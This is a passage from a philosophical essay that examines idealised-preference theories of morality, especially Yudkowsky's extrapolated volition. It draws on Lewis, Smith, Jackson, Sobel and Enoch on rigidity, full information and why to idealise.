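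Another commenter then suggested that, on Yudkowsky's view, idealised desires fix what moral words refer to but are not part of what those words refer to. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded good to him, but that he wanted to put it without the notion of reference, which he thought first needed explaining in more basic terms.

The correction weakens one of his arguments. *By Which It May Be Judged* claims that what is right must be a matter of logic, because no change to the physical world could make it good to slaughter babies. But no physical change could make water anything other than H2O, and nobody concludes that water's composition is a matter of logic. If 'right' is rigid, that alone explains why we can't describe a situation in which different things are right.

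### Two situations behind every claim

A claim about what is right can involve two situations, the one in which somebody makes it and the one it describes. The pill can come before or after either of them. Call the standard that your way of deciding leads to now the *kind* standard, and the one it would lead to after the pill the *murderous* standard. If 'right' is rigid, it picks out the following:

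| When you speak | Describing yourself without the pill's effects | Describing yourself with the pill's effects |
|---|---|---|
| Before taking the pill | Kind standard | Kind standard |
| After taking the pill | Murderous standard | Murderous standard |

Each row contains the same standard twice because 'right' keeps its reference whichever situation you describe. The rows differ because changing your mind changes what 'right' refers to when you use it. On a plain dispositional theory, 'right' would instead refer to the kind standard throughout the left-hand column and the murderous standard throughout the right-hand column, whenever you spoke.

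We can put this in symbols. Let *e*(*s*) be the standard that results from extending your way of deciding as it is in situation *s*. If you speak in situation *s* about situation *t*, then:

- on the plain theory, 'right' picks out *e*(*t*)
- on the rigid theory, 'right' picks out *e*(*s*).

These are the same whenever *s* and *t* are the same, as in the top left and bottom right cells. So the two theories always agree about people who are discussing their own situation, and we can tell the theories apart only by asking people to describe a situation in which their preferences are different.

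Two-dimensional semantics uses tables like this one to study meaning. Its main idea is that a sentence can be true whenever someone says it about their own situation, yet false of another situation. One example is 'the right acts are those that my way of deciding would lead to'. You can know that this is true of your own situation without investigating your own mind. But it is false of the situation in the top right cell, where your way of deciding would lead to murder and murder is still wrong. Likewise, anyone who understood how the bar fixed the metre could know without measuring the bar that it was a metre long, although it could have been longer.

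A more careful version adds the word 'actual', as in 'the right acts are those that my *actual* way of deciding would lead to'. This is true whoever says it, and it remains true of every situation the speaker describes, because 'actual' always refers to the speaker's own situation.

### Is extrapolated volition analytic or synthetic?

The distinction between the two directions helps to settle one of the labels that Arbital gives to extrapolated volition, 'more synthetic than analytic'. Suppose Marco wants to know whether burning down the merchant's warehouse is right. In principle he could reason as follows:

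1. 'Right', as I use it now, picks out the standard that my actual way of deciding leads to when it is extended.
2. My actual way of deciding is M, where M is a complete description of the relevant parts of my mind.
3. Extending M leads to a standard that forbids acts of a certain kind.
4. Burning down the warehouse is an act of that kind.
5. So burning down the warehouse is not right.

According to Yudkowsky's theory, step 1 follows from the meaning of 'right', so we can know it without studying Marco's brain or the warehouse. Steps 2 and 4 are ordinary empirical claims. The conclusion depends on them, so Marco can know it only a posteriori.

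One of Arbital's two reasons for the label is that we have no a priori knowledge of our own starting state of mind, which is the point about step 2. This is a good reason to think we can't discover which particular acts are right just by reflecting on the word.

The other reason is that we don't have enough computing power to complete the extrapolation in step 3, which doesn't support the label at all. Nobody knows the digit in the googolth decimal place of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros), and perhaps no computer will ever calculate it. Yet that digit has the same status as the ones we learn at school. Frege and Kant would have disagreed about whether the truth about it is analytic, but completing the calculation wouldn't have changed either's mind. If Marco had a complete and accurate description of M, he might still be unable to work out what it leads to, but he would no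 longer be missing any empirical fact about his mind.

The theory's only account of rightness is the one in step 1, which is an analytic reduction. The best case for calling the theory synthetic relies on a different identity, between rightness and the standard that 'right' picks out, written out in full with all its provisions about friendship, fairness and everything else. That identity claim would be synthetic, like the claim that water is H2O, but nobody can write out the standard, and the theory doesn't try to.

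Step 1 may propose a new use of 'right' rather than describe what people already mean by it. It would still be analytic once people adopted that use, like the astronomers' definition of 'planet'. To make it synthetic, Yudkowsky would have to argue, as Boyd does for moral words, that people's use of 'right' has always tracked the results of extrapolation, even though this is not part of what they mean. Arbital contains no such argument.

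### 'Too close for comfort'

Lewis did not think that making 'value' rigid removes the worry about the pill. He says his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been disposed differently, but "it comes too close for comfort".

The table shows why. The person in the bottom row uses 'right' by the same rule as the person in the top row, is just as confident, and speaks truly when they say "murder is right". The person in the top row can reply that murder is wrong in every situation, including that one, but the person in the bottom row can say the same about kindness. Rigidity guarantees that each will condemn the other, but it gives neither any further reason to think their own standard is better.

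Smith made a similar objection in 1989, in his contribution to the symposium with Lewis and Johnston. People who grin constantly annoyed him, but he didn't much care whether they continued to. If someone gave him a method and a motive for getting rid of the dislike, he would readily consider doing so, but he wouldn't consider getting rid of his concern for justice in this way. One explanation is that he actually dislikes anyone who doesn't care about justice, including himself in any imaginary situation where he has stopped caring.

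Smith accepted that this might be a real difference between the two attitudes, but thought it did not make the concern for justice less arbitrary. In another possible situation, he cares only about himself and dislikes the actual Smith for caring about other people. He thought it more plausible that we condemn our imaginary selves because we believe we are *justified* in caring about justice.

His own theory was meant to provide that justification, because if all rational beings would care about justice, a pill that stopped you caring would make you less rational. He could then explain what is wrong with the pill without relying on rigidity, but only if rational beings would agree.

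### What if you have already taken the pill?

A pill that changes your preferences is easiest to condemn before you take it. Suppose instead you find an old medical record showing that a doctor gave you such a pill when you were three, and that it permanently changed what you care about. You had been on course to care a great deal about animal suffering, but now you hardly care about it at all.

Most people who read this in their own records would probably wonder whether they were wrong about animals. On Yudkowsky's theory, the discovery might well be relevant, because extrapolation includes learning more about yourself. If you would disown your indifference once you knew where it came from, it isn't part of the standard that your word 'right' refers to. But if the pill was strong enough, you would still endorse your indifference. The theory then implies that your indifference is correct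 by that standard, and that the person you would otherwise have become would have cared about something other than what is right. Rigidity doesn't avoid this result, because it ties the word to your actual preferences, which came from the pill.

The theory rules out doubt about whether your extrapolated preferences, correctly worked out, are a good guide to what is right. Lewis defended this consequence for his own theory. In *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) quotes his view that when we investigate values, we ignore the possibility that they differ from what we are disposed to value. He thought we ignore it because "no such possibility exists".

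Svavarsdóttir offers a modest counterexample, a person who cares a lot about having clean and tidy surroundings but doubts that tidiness has much value. Lewis can fairly reply that valuing something means *desiring to desire* it, and the tidy person may well wish to be less fussy. The case of the medical record is harder for Lewis to answer, because we can suppose that the pill also changed which desires you want to have. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not defended his theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept of value, but that someone might still defend it as a reform of that concept.

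### Different speakers, different meanings

The rows of the table could also stand for two people. Marco and his neighbour may each use 'right' rigidly, but for different standards, so making the word rigid does not help solve the problem of Moral Twin Earth.

Some philosophers think this dependence on speakers is harmless. There is an old riddle about how many legs a dog would have if we called its tail a leg. The answer is four, because calling a tail a leg doesn't make it one. What the word 'leg' refers to depends on us, as it does for every word, but changing what it refers to wouldn't change how many legs dogs have.

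Sharon Street objected that other communities could have used their evaluative words for different properties, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would show whose sense of 'good' was better. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) endorses Timothy Williamson's reply that each community might still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. Boyd made the same point in 1988 about the subject matter of each community's moral inquiry.

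This reply shows that a theory can let minds fix the reference of 'right' without making murder right whenever somebody wants it to be, but it is less reassuring about what to do. If two communities use 'leg' differently, they can clear up the confusion by introducing another word, and nothing important is left to argue about. But if Marco and his neighbour introduced separate words for their two standards, they would still have to decide whether to stop the fire, and each would use their own word to decide.

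The same problem can arise within one life, because Arbital ties the reference of 'right' to a person *at a single moment*. It doesn't arise when an argument changes your mind, because your way of deciding already included a readiness to respond to good arguments. The standard stays the same, and your earlier opinion was mistaken. But if a pill changes your mind, it changes the standard, and your earlier opinion may have been correct by the standard you had then.

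Many real changes in preference are hard to classify. Someone who has a baby may come to care much more about the safety of strangers' children, partly because they notice things they had overlooked and partly because of hormonal changes and lack of sleep. If this is like hearing a good argument, the new parent has learned that they used to care too little, but if it is like taking a pill that changes their preferences, they now use 'right' for something else and may not have been mistaken before.

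## Can the ideal conditions be described without moral terms?

An idealised-preference theorist needs to say which changes in a person count as improvements in order to decide whether the new parent has learned something or has only changed. But "improvement" is an evaluative word. If it means a change that leads people to want better things, the theorist has explained goodness in terms of itself.

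The theorist can describe the ideal conditions in purely factual terms, but then it may be unclear why the resulting wants matter. Suppose someone proposes that a thing is good if you would want it after thinking for ten more years. If a sect recruited you in the second year, few people would accept that whatever you wanted in the tenth was good. We could add that nobody may manipulate you, but manipulation seems to differ from teaching partly because a manipulator gives you bad reasons.

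Anyone who wants to reduce goodness to idealised preferences faces a dilemma. If the ideal conditions are purely descriptive, the preferences they produce may have no authority. If the theorist chooses the conditions because they lead to good answers, the definition seems to rely on the notion of goodness it was meant to explain.

A definition may depend on a moral standard that its wording doesn't mention. A parliament might set the voting age at 18 because it thinks most people are mature enough to vote by then. The law mentions only age, so an official can apply it without any opinion about maturity. Similarly, Firth may have made the ideal observer impartial because he thought impartial people judge well, but "gives no particular person special weight" describes someone's psychology, so the definition isn't circular. However, nobody thinks that being 18 is what maturity *is*. The law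 uses age as a rough stand-in for a standard that people already had. If a theorist picks ideal conditions because they give the right answers, rightness also looks like a standard that people already had.

### 'Mature' folk morality

According to Jackson's moral functionalism, moral words name whatever properties fit *mature* folk morality. The word 'mature' causes trouble. Yablo, in *Red, Bitter, Best*, a critical notice of Jackson's book, points out that moral opinion could develop in a direction we would consider misguided, since future moralists might rely on slanted analogies or give in to self-interest. We are not committed to deferring to whatever people come to think. If we should defer to anyone, it is to people who have thought things through carefully, reasonably and with due concern for everybody, and these are all evaluative terms.

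Jackson could treat 'reasonable' in the same way as 'right', so that it names whatever property fits our mature theory of reasonableness. But the mature theory is the one we would reach by developing our present theory along the most reasonable lines, so the account is circular. Suppose our present views could develop in two ways. On one path people come to trust statistics more and anecdotes less, and they end up with a theory on which this was the reasonable way to develop. On the other path they come to trust their elders more, and end up with a theory on which *that* was reasonable. If *m*(*d*) is the theory at the end of path *d*, Jackson's definition amounts to this:

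*d is the most reasonable path if and only if m(d) ranks d as the most reasonable path.*

Both paths pass the test. A Ramsey sentence doesn't help. It can define several connected words together only when we already have a theory containing them, and the problem here is to choose that theory.

Yablo considers what Jackson might concede. Perhaps 'reasonable' names a definite descriptive property, but Jackson's instructions identify it only for someone who already knows which property it is. In that case we couldn't work out what is reasonable from descriptive information alone, and Jackson's reduction requires that we can. Or perhaps several descriptive properties fit the role and none fits it better than the others. If Jackson instead leaves 'reasonable' as an irreducibly evaluative word, he has explained some evaluative words in terms of another.

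Jackson is optimistic about writing down what 'rational' means. He argues that we are finite creatures who convey useful information by calling people rational, so our use of the word must follow some pattern that we could in principle extract. This is plausible, but a pattern extracted from our present use would include our present mistakes, and Jackson appealed to *mature* opinion to remove them.

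Yablo also objects to how Jackson treats someone who is still unsure at the end of the debate. Jackson thinks that once folk morality is mature, we can dismiss the question whether what fits the 'right' role is really right. Yablo replies that we want to leave room for a brilliant dissenter who shows that everyone has been acting contrary to reason. It would be dogmatic to tell this person that they just meant something else by 'reasonable', and Yablo doubts that people will become more tolerant of dogmatism as their views mature. If he is right, no description of ideal conditions could settle the question, however detailed, because we would still want to leave room for future critics.

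### Good arguments and hacked brains

Extrapolated volition has a similar problem with arguments. It is supposed to expose a person to moral arguments, but not to things that would change their mind by hacking their brain, such as the rotating spirals in Arbital's example, so Yudkowsky needs a way to tell the two apart.

Logicians can define deductive validity without evaluative terms, since an argument is valid if its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false. But validity isn't enough to describe the ideal conditions, because a bigot can reason validly from bigoted premises, and much of what changes people's moral views isn't deductive. A photograph of a slaughterhouse might make someone give up meat although they already knew everything it shows. It may have helped them appreciate what they knew, or it may have only triggered their squeamishness, as a photograph of open-heart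 surgery would. The natural way to distinguish these cases is to say that the photograph gives the viewer a good reason in the first but not in the second, and "good reason" is a normative term.

In Arbital's account, the person's own standards determine which influences count. Whether someone would endorse a condition is a psychological fact, so this keeps moral terms out of the definition. It also gives the result some authority for that person, since the test comes from their own standards rather than somebody else's.

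However, Yudkowsky still has to say which version of the person does the endorsing. If it is the present one, the standards may be poor. A member of a sect might believe that whatever the leader says is a good argument and that outsiders' objections are tricks. Extrapolating this person by their own standards would probably make them even more devoted. If an improved version does the endorsing, we need conditions for *that* improvement, then a standard for choosing those conditions, and so on. The regress either continues for ever or stops at a standard that nobody has improved.

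We might stop at standards that the person would keep after using them to evaluate those same standards. But the sect member's standards could easily meet this condition, because the leader presumably teaches people to trust the leader.

People's present standards contain more than this example suggests. The sect member probably also thinks we should be wary of believing anyone who profits from being believed, and applies this rule to car dealers. An extrapolation could apply it to the leader too. Stopping at present standards may therefore work well for most people. It keeps the theory reductive, but it doesn't guarantee a decent result, and Yudkowsky would have to accept that "right", as a few people use it, refers to something horrible.

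### What is full information?

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, several philosophers argued that the idea of a fully informed person is much less clear than it seems. They were questioning what looks like the safest of the ideal conditions, since knowing more is easy to describe without moral terms.

David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that a fact must be presented in some way, and that different presentations of the same fact can produce different wants. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90 people in 100 survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die from it. These state the same fact, but the patient might agree to the operation after hearing one and refuse it after hearing the other. Brandt asks for vivid information, but a film of the operation and a film of a recovered patient playing tennis can be equally vivid and accurate. If we show the patient both, the order may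 affect what they want. If we ask for the presentation that gives a *fair* impression of the operation, we have used an evaluative word.

Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and David Sobel developed related objections in the mid-1990s. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his example of first kisses. To compare all the first kisses you might have had, you would need to know what each would be like. But after experiencing a few, you could no longer find out what another would have been like for someone who had never kissed anybody. Your memory could be wiped each time, but to compare the kisses you would eventually have to remember them all together, as a person with a great deal of experience.

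Rosati argued that a person's character also affects what a life is like for them. A devout monk may find years of silence peaceful, while a restless sceptic would find them unbearable. To appreciate both the monk's life and a life of argument and travel, an ideally informed person would have to respond as the monk does and as the sceptic does. It is hard to see how anyone could have both characters at once. If the person had one and then the other, we would need to know which character they should have when they made the final choice between the lives.

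Loeb questioned whether we should trust such a person even if they could exist. Someone vividly aware of all the suffering in the world might despair and stop wanting anything. They might also become so unlike you that their opinion of your life mattered no more to you than a stranger's. We could stipulate that the ideal person doesn't despair, but we would have to justify this. If we do so by claiming that despair is the wrong response to the facts, the ideal conditions depend on a prior view about which responses are right.

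An idealised-preference theorist could require less information. As Sobel notes, Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and Lewis required accurate imagination rather than knowledge of everything. The theorist could also include only relevant facts, where a fact is relevant if learning it would change what the person wants. This test is purely psychological, but it counts too many facts as relevant. Allan Gibbard observed that a vivid awareness of what was happening in other people's digestive systems might put you off eating in company. But you wouldn't conclude from this that dinner with friends had never been good for you.

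### When the improvement changes the thing we are asking about

The conditional fallacy is the mistake of describing something by what would happen under certain conditions when those conditions would change the thing being described. A chameleon might be green in the dark but turn red whenever someone switches on a light. If we defined its colour as the colour it would look in good light, we would have to call it red while it sat in the dark, although it is green then.

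Robert Johnson argued in 1999 that accounts that explain reasons in terms of ideal agents make this mistake. In one of his examples, a man who believes he is James Bond has an excellent reason to see a psychiatrist. But if he were fully rational, he would not have the delusion and so would not want to see one. In a similar example from Mark Schroeder, a man called Nate loves surprise parties, and his friends are hiding in the next room to throw him one. This gives him a reason to go in. But if he knew all the facts, the party would not surprise him, and he would have no reason to go in.

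The adviser model handles these cases quite well. An improved version of the deluded man wouldn't need a psychiatrist but would want his deluded self to see one, and a fully informed Nate would want the ignorant Nate to go into the next room.

Defenders of the adviser model still have to explain why the adviser would give good advice. A fully informed version of you might feel contempt for you, or have no interest in you. We can't say that the adviser wants what is good for you, since the adviser's wants are supposed to explain what is good for you. Railton's version avoids this problem by having the adviser consider what they would want if they were about to be in your position. The adviser then needs only ordinary concern about their own future, which we can describe in psychological terms. The adviser model is therefore compatible with reduction, but it still has all the problems about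 full information, because the adviser has to know what your possible lives would be like.

### The entanglement problem

A further objection to these theories depends only on their structure. Risberg (2018), in *The Entanglement Problem and Idealization in Moral Philosophy*, argues that in some possible cases a person ought to do something if and only if an idealised agent would *not* endorse it.

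We can construct a case like this with a demon and an apple. You love apples and there is one in front of you. If your ideal adviser would endorse your eating it, the demon will make sure that eating it causes a disaster. Otherwise the apple is just a tasty apple. Then:

1. According to the theory, you ought to eat the apple if and only if your adviser would endorse your eating it.
2. Because of the demon, you ought to eat it if and only if your adviser would not endorse your eating it.
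3. So your adviser would endorse it if and only if your adviser would not endorse it.

This is a contradiction, so either the theory is false or the case isn't as it seems. Making the adviser wiser or better informed doesn't remove the contradiction, because the demon reacts to the endorsement itself.

Samuelsson (2024), in *A Response to the Entanglement Problem for Idealization Theories in Moral Philosophy*, denies that Risberg's example is a genuine entanglement case, and thinks the reason it fails strongly suggests that there are no such cases. In the version above, an idealised-preference theorist would have to reject step 2. The adviser knows about the demon and so won't endorse eating the apple. The theorist can therefore deny that you ought to eat it, even though eating it would be pleasant and harmless. This is consistent but awkward, because an adviser who cared about you would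 surely be glad if you ate it. If being glad counts as endorsement, the contradiction returns. If it doesn't, the theorist needs to explain why the theory relies on endorsement rather than gladness.

A theory about what rightness consists in has to give consistent answers in every possible case, including cases with demons like this. Such demons are rare, so the problem wouldn't matter for a theory that only used ideal advisers as a guide.

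### Why idealise?

These difficulties all arise because the theories appeal to wants that people don't actually have. They do so to avoid the problems of *naive relativism*, the view that an act is wrong for you if you disapprove of it. As *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) points out, naive relativism makes everyone infallible, so nobody could make moral progress and reflection would be pointless.

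In his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch argued that people who think attitudes *make* things good can't appeal to this reason. His main comparison is with a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a watch in good condition is more likely to show it correctly. But if the reading on your watch determined the time, any reading would be correct, and you would have no such reason to charge the battery.

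A realist who thinks goodness is independent of our attitudes can say that knowledge and calm are useful because they make us better at detecting what is good. But if our wants determine what is good, there is no independent goodness for us to detect, so it is unclear why informed wants should count for more than uninformed ones.

Enoch considered several other answers that a believer in attitude-dependence might give. One is that idealised theories agree better with our judgments about particular cases. He granted that they might, but thought a theory needs more support than that, since we could invent any number of theories that fit the same cases. Starting with actual wants and then patching the theory whenever it gives a bad answer looks arbitrary.

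Lewis had suggested a different answer, based on how we justify our opinions about value. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replied that we do this because we believe, perhaps wrongly, that it helps us discover values that are already there. So the practice fits realism better.

The last answer Enoch considered was that our ordinary thinking about value is confused and that an idealised-preference theory is a sensible replacement for it. He accepted that his argument doesn't refute this. That is a large concession, because Brandt and Railton both proposed their definitions as reforms. The argument is a bigger problem for Firth and the early Smith, who meant to describe the moral concepts we already have.

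According to Enoch, people who think attitudes make things good have to choose between relying on actual wants and relying on idealised ones. They have a natural reason to rely on actual wants, which connect a person's good with what moves that person, but the results are hopeless. Idealised wants give better results, but the only good reason to rely on them is one that a realist can give.

### Wanting the thing as it really is

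Sobel thinks Enoch overlooked the best reason for idealising, which is to give people an accurate impression of the options they are choosing between. A researcher who wanted to find out which ice cream you like best would clean your palate between samples, vary the order and make sure you were equally hungry each time. They could do this without knowing your favourite flavour, and nobody thinks you have a favourite that is independent of your likes and dislikes. The researcher takes these precautions so that you get an accurate impression of how each flavour tastes, which is a non-evaluative fact that your preference doesn't create.

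He thinks the same holds for larger choices. Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't realise that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. In one sense, she wants the marriage she falsely imagines rather than the one she would actually have. If someone's wants determine what is good for them, it is natural to rely on the wants that are really for their objects, which are the ones that survive an accurate view of those objects.

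Sobel also rejects Enoch's claim that actual wants are the natural starting point. Railton had argued that a person's good must not be alien to them. But when you visit a new town, you ask the locals where to eat, and you don't feel that the tastes you would develop there threaten who you are. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" appeals to the child's own likes, although the child doesn't have them yet.

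He makes a fair point against the suspicion that these theorists choose their conditions to get the answers they want. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. Anyone trying to guarantee a particular answer would choose conditions with more predictable results.

This reply works well for theories about a person's own good, but it doesn't justify every condition that idealised-preference theorists impose. If I want my daughter to get the last dose of a medicine instead of a stranger's child, I may know exactly what I am asking for. Sobel's reason for idealising therefore doesn't support Firth's requirement that the observer be impartial, and it gives little support to Smith's requirement that a rational person's desires be coherent and unified.

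The reply also assumes that what Sobel calls a perfect forecast of each option is possible, but his own example of first kisses casts doubt on this. He accepts that if nobody could have such a forecast, full-information theories would be in trouble. A theorist could settle for a more accurate forecast rather than a perfect one, but would then have to say how accurate it needs to be. Enoch replied directly to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* and maintained his objection.

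Dorsey argues that both sides misunderstand the purpose of idealisation. He thinks the central idea of subjectivism (roughly, the view that a person's attitudes make things good for them) itself requires us to idealise those attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists do.

How much a subjectivist can idealise also depends on what makes a theory subjective. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, consider the proposal that a theory of well-being is subjective if attitudes that have no warrant of their own help to make things good for us. A liking for pineapple is presumably such an attitude, since it needs no justification. By this test, a theorist can correct people's mistakes about what pineapple tastes like and still be a subjectivist. But if the ideal conditions admit only attitudes that the value of their objects already justifies, the theory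 is objective.

In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) defends his theory that your reasons are the facts you would act on if you were rational, and offers two further replies to Enoch. In one, he accepts that people ordinarily think of reasons as independent of our attitudes, but proposes that we revise that idea. He compares this with colour. Many philosophers think research on vision has shown that colours depend on perceivers, but we still distinguish how a leaf looks to a normal perceiver in daylight from how it looks under a red lamp. Tanyi objects that revising our view of colour changes nothing very important, whereas reasons that depended on us might not be reasons at all.

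Jurjako also replies that people don't ordinarily assume that reasons are independent, and he cites psychological studies that found no clear commitment to moral objectivity. Another critic, Yifan Sun, thinks these studies are neutral on the question. Jurjako answers that neutrality would be enough, since Enoch needs ordinary thought to favour objectivity.

In Jurjako's view, the main purpose of idealising is to separate what seems to be a reason from what is one. This explains why a theorist needs *some* idealising conditions, but it doesn't help to choose between them. If we defined your reasons as what you would act on after a blow to the head, you could also be mistaken about your reasons now, yet nobody would accept that definition. Sobel's account at least explains why accurate information is a better condition than a blow to the head.

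### Keeping one normative word

A theorist might choose not to describe the conditions in purely factual terms. Jurjako, for example, doesn't try to define 'rational' in non-normative terms. He notes that biologists and cognitive scientists use the concept successfully without being able to reduce it, and thinks a naturalist may do the same. By 'rational' he means something fairly undemanding, close to pursuing one's ends effectively and avoiding self-defeating patterns of thought and action.

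Smith's definition of desirability also relies on a normative notion, the immunity of desires to reasoned criticism. If we can't explain this notion further, Smith has reduced facts about desirability to facts about rationality, which is an interesting result but not a full reduction. Someone who found moral facts mysterious because they are normative would find facts about reasoned criticism just as mysterious.

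The answer also depends on how demanding the notion of rationality is. If rationality requires only effectiveness and coherence, Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who aims to maximise suffering, can be rational. If it also rules out Caligula's aim, it seems to contain some of the moral content that Smith wanted to explain.

### Going back to actual desires

The simplest response to Enoch is to give up idealisation and ground reasons or personal good in what people actually want. This would still be a reduction, since actual wants are ordinary psychological facts, but it would no longer be an idealised-preference theory.

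An account based on people's actual wants is more plausible than it sounds. Regan Reitsma, one of Jurjako's critics, discusses Williams's case of the man who mistakes petrol for gin, whom Reitsma calls Sippy. We can explain why Sippy shouldn't drink what is in his glass without asking what he would want if he knew more. He wants a gin and tonic now, and drinking petrol won't get him one. Donald Hubin similarly bases his account on what people actually want for its own sake. If you are disappointed when you get what you thought you wanted, this is a *sign* that you didn't want it for its own sake.

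Reitsma adds that idealising may remove the desire that matters. If Sippy thought hard about dishonest waiters, he might become too frightened to drink in any bar. This wouldn't show that he had no reason to order a gin and tonic in the first place. Jurjako replies that the adviser model doesn't require Sippy to go through this process, because a rational adviser can take his present desires as they are. He also suspects that Reitsma tacitly assumes some idealisation, since it is hard to say what is advisable for Sippy without asking what a better-informed person would advise.

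Enoch also challenges Hubin's view, which counts only actual wants for things people want for their own sake. Enoch asks why only these should count. Sobel infers from this that, on Enoch's view, someone who thinks wants make things good should start by counting every want, including Sippy's want to drink what is in the glass. This is hard to believe as an account of anyone's good, which gives us some reason to doubt that actual wants have the privileged position Enoch gives them.

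Actual-desire views have more trouble with mistakes that aren't about means. Suppose someone hates a neighbouring people but would stop after spending a month in one of its villages. The hatred isn't a means to anything, so better information about means wouldn't remove it. Hubin could look for another actual want that conflicts with the hatred, such as a wish to be fair, but the person may not have one. A theorist who thinks this person is mistaken about what is worth wanting has to appeal to wants the person doesn't yet have.

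Even then, the person needn't accept the opinion of their better-informed self. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that hypothetical versions of you can't tell you what to value "unless you choose to let them". If so, descriptive conditions can produce wants that have authority, but only because you now decide to trust people who have met those conditions. This keeps goodness out of the definition, but it also means that someone who prefers to go on hating, and knows that a month in the village would change their mind, makes no mistake by deciding not to go.

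## Can a computable procedure fix what moral words refer to?

On Yudkowsky's theory, someone who refuses to spend a month in the village because it would end their hatred may be mistaken. If their present way of deciding, suitably extended, would lead them to give up the hatred, the hatred is wrong, just as a sum can be wrong even if the person who did it refuses to check it. The comparison suggests that a step-by-step procedure could fix what moral words refer to.

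### Counting apples

Arbital compares moral judgment with counting. If there are six apples on a table, their number is the output of a function (a rule that takes a description of the table as input and returns a number), not a label on the apples. If human brains had developed to do something other than count when people looked at tables, people would have had a different function in mind, but there would still have been six apples.

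Yudkowsky thinks rightness is the output of a much larger function of this kind. People can know something about a function without being able to write it down. Someone who often miscounts and has no idea what numbers are can still be sure that the number of apples isn't a paperclip. Similarly, Arbital argues, we know enough about morality to rule out that it consists only of making paperclips.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Meaning of Right* (2008) imagines people whose brains automatically register the remainder when the number of things in a group is divided by five. To them, 17 stones and 2 stones look alike in a certain way. They may never have heard of division, and may think this likeness is a physical feature of the stones, like electric charge. They would be wrong about that, but right that the two groups have something in common.

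The essay also describes a simple machine for saving a child's life, which searches through possible actions and marks those that would lead to the child's survival. The mark's meaning depends on how the machine assigns it, whatever name the programmers give it. Yudkowsky thinks our word 'should' works like this mark, but is assigned by a huge computation based on whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and so on.

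### What the procedure would need

Nobody can write this computation out, so a theorist has to specify it indirectly. A procedure that starts from a person's mind needs three parts:

- **a description of the mind**, *m*, which says what the person believes and wants and how they respond to arguments
- **rules for revising it**, *r*, which say what to add or correct, and in what order
- **a rule for reading off the answer**, *a*, which turns the revised mind's reactions into a verdict.

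An act *x* is then right, as this person uses the word, if and only if *a*(*r*(*m*), *x*) = yes.

The last part is easy to overlook. Suppose the revised Marco feels that burning down the warehouse would be wrong, but would do it anyway in a moment of anger. Arson is then right if the procedure is based on what he would do, but wrong if it is based on what he would approve of.

The rules for revision must not depend on their own result. In a comment on *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky explains that we can't define a person's extrapolated volition as whatever it should be according to that same extrapolated volition, because such a definition "either doesn't halt, or outputs anything".

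### Meaning, reference and evidence

A procedure could be related to the word 'right' in several ways. A simpler example is litmus paper, which acids turn red. Dipping the paper in a liquid could have any of these roles:

- **It could give the meaning of 'acid'.** If 'acid' just means 'turns litmus red', vinegar would not have been an acid if litmus had been a different dye.
- **It could fix the reference of 'acid'.** Suppose people introduced the word for whatever chemical feature in fact makes liquids turn litmus red. Vinegar would then still have been an acid if litmus had been a different dye.
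- **It could supply evidence.** If 'acid' already has a definition that doesn't involve litmus, the test is useful but can be wrong.

Someone who thinks goodness has nothing to do with what anyone wants could still use extrapolation as evidence about what is good, so an idealised-preference theorist has to give extrapolation one of the other two roles.

In an online debate about Yudkowsky's theory, one critic argued that extrapolation can only supply evidence. The critic imagined a procedure called Coherent Extrapolated Pi Estimation, which estimates the trillionth digit of pi by working out what somebody would say it was if they knew more and thought for longer. The procedure might be very reliable, but 'the trillionth digit of pi' doesn't mean 'what I would say after extrapolation'. Extrapolation doesn't fix the phrase's reference either, because pi is the ratio of a circle's circumference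 to its diameter, and that ratio already settles every digit. The critic thought the same was true of moral questions.

Arbital itself has an example like this. Suppose you ask a superintelligent machine how many grains of sand your brain would think were on a beach if it knew everything the machine knows. You would learn the true number, but your brain's answer wouldn't be what made that number correct.

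The best reply is that extrapolation helps identify *which question* a person is asking, as well as answer it. *Morality as Fixed Computation* compares two calculators. When you press '2 + 3', one works out what 2 + 3 is, and the other works out what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first calculator. The philosopher Toby Ord had summarised Yudkowsky's theory as saying that 'I should do X' means 'I would try to do X if I were fully informed'. Yudkowsky rejected this summary because, in his view, the question we ask is about things like how to save people and how everyone can have more fun, not about ourselves.

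Yudkowsky can therefore agree with the critic that 'right' doesn't mean 'what my extrapolation would favour'. A mathematician can define pi in one line, but if nobody can write out the moral question, we have to pick it out by pointing to the minds that ask it. Similarly, an engineer who finds an unlabelled calculator might study its circuits and discover that it multiplies. The circuits determine that the calculator is multiplying 19 by 103, but they don't make the answer 1,957. On this reply, the procedure fixes what 'right' refers to.

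Minds can change the questions they ask. Ord gave the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's starting point includes her readiness to respond to those arguments, so her word 'should' probably already refers to what maximises everyone's pleasure. A critic could object that Mary may have been asking what is right all along, and that the arguments gave her a better answer, as a better calculation gives a better estimate of pi.

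This question is hard to settle because we have no independent way to check moral answers. If 90 calculators in 100 gave 1,967 as the answer to 19 × 103, we could show they were wrong by laying out 103 rows of 19 pebbles and counting them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* (2008) pointed out that morality has no such check, so we can only compare one mind's answers with another's. Yudkowsky could reply that moral mistakes are possible even if they are hard to find, since a mind can fail to carry out its own procedure correctly. That reply requires a fact about which procedure the mind is carrying out.

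### Which function is a brain running?

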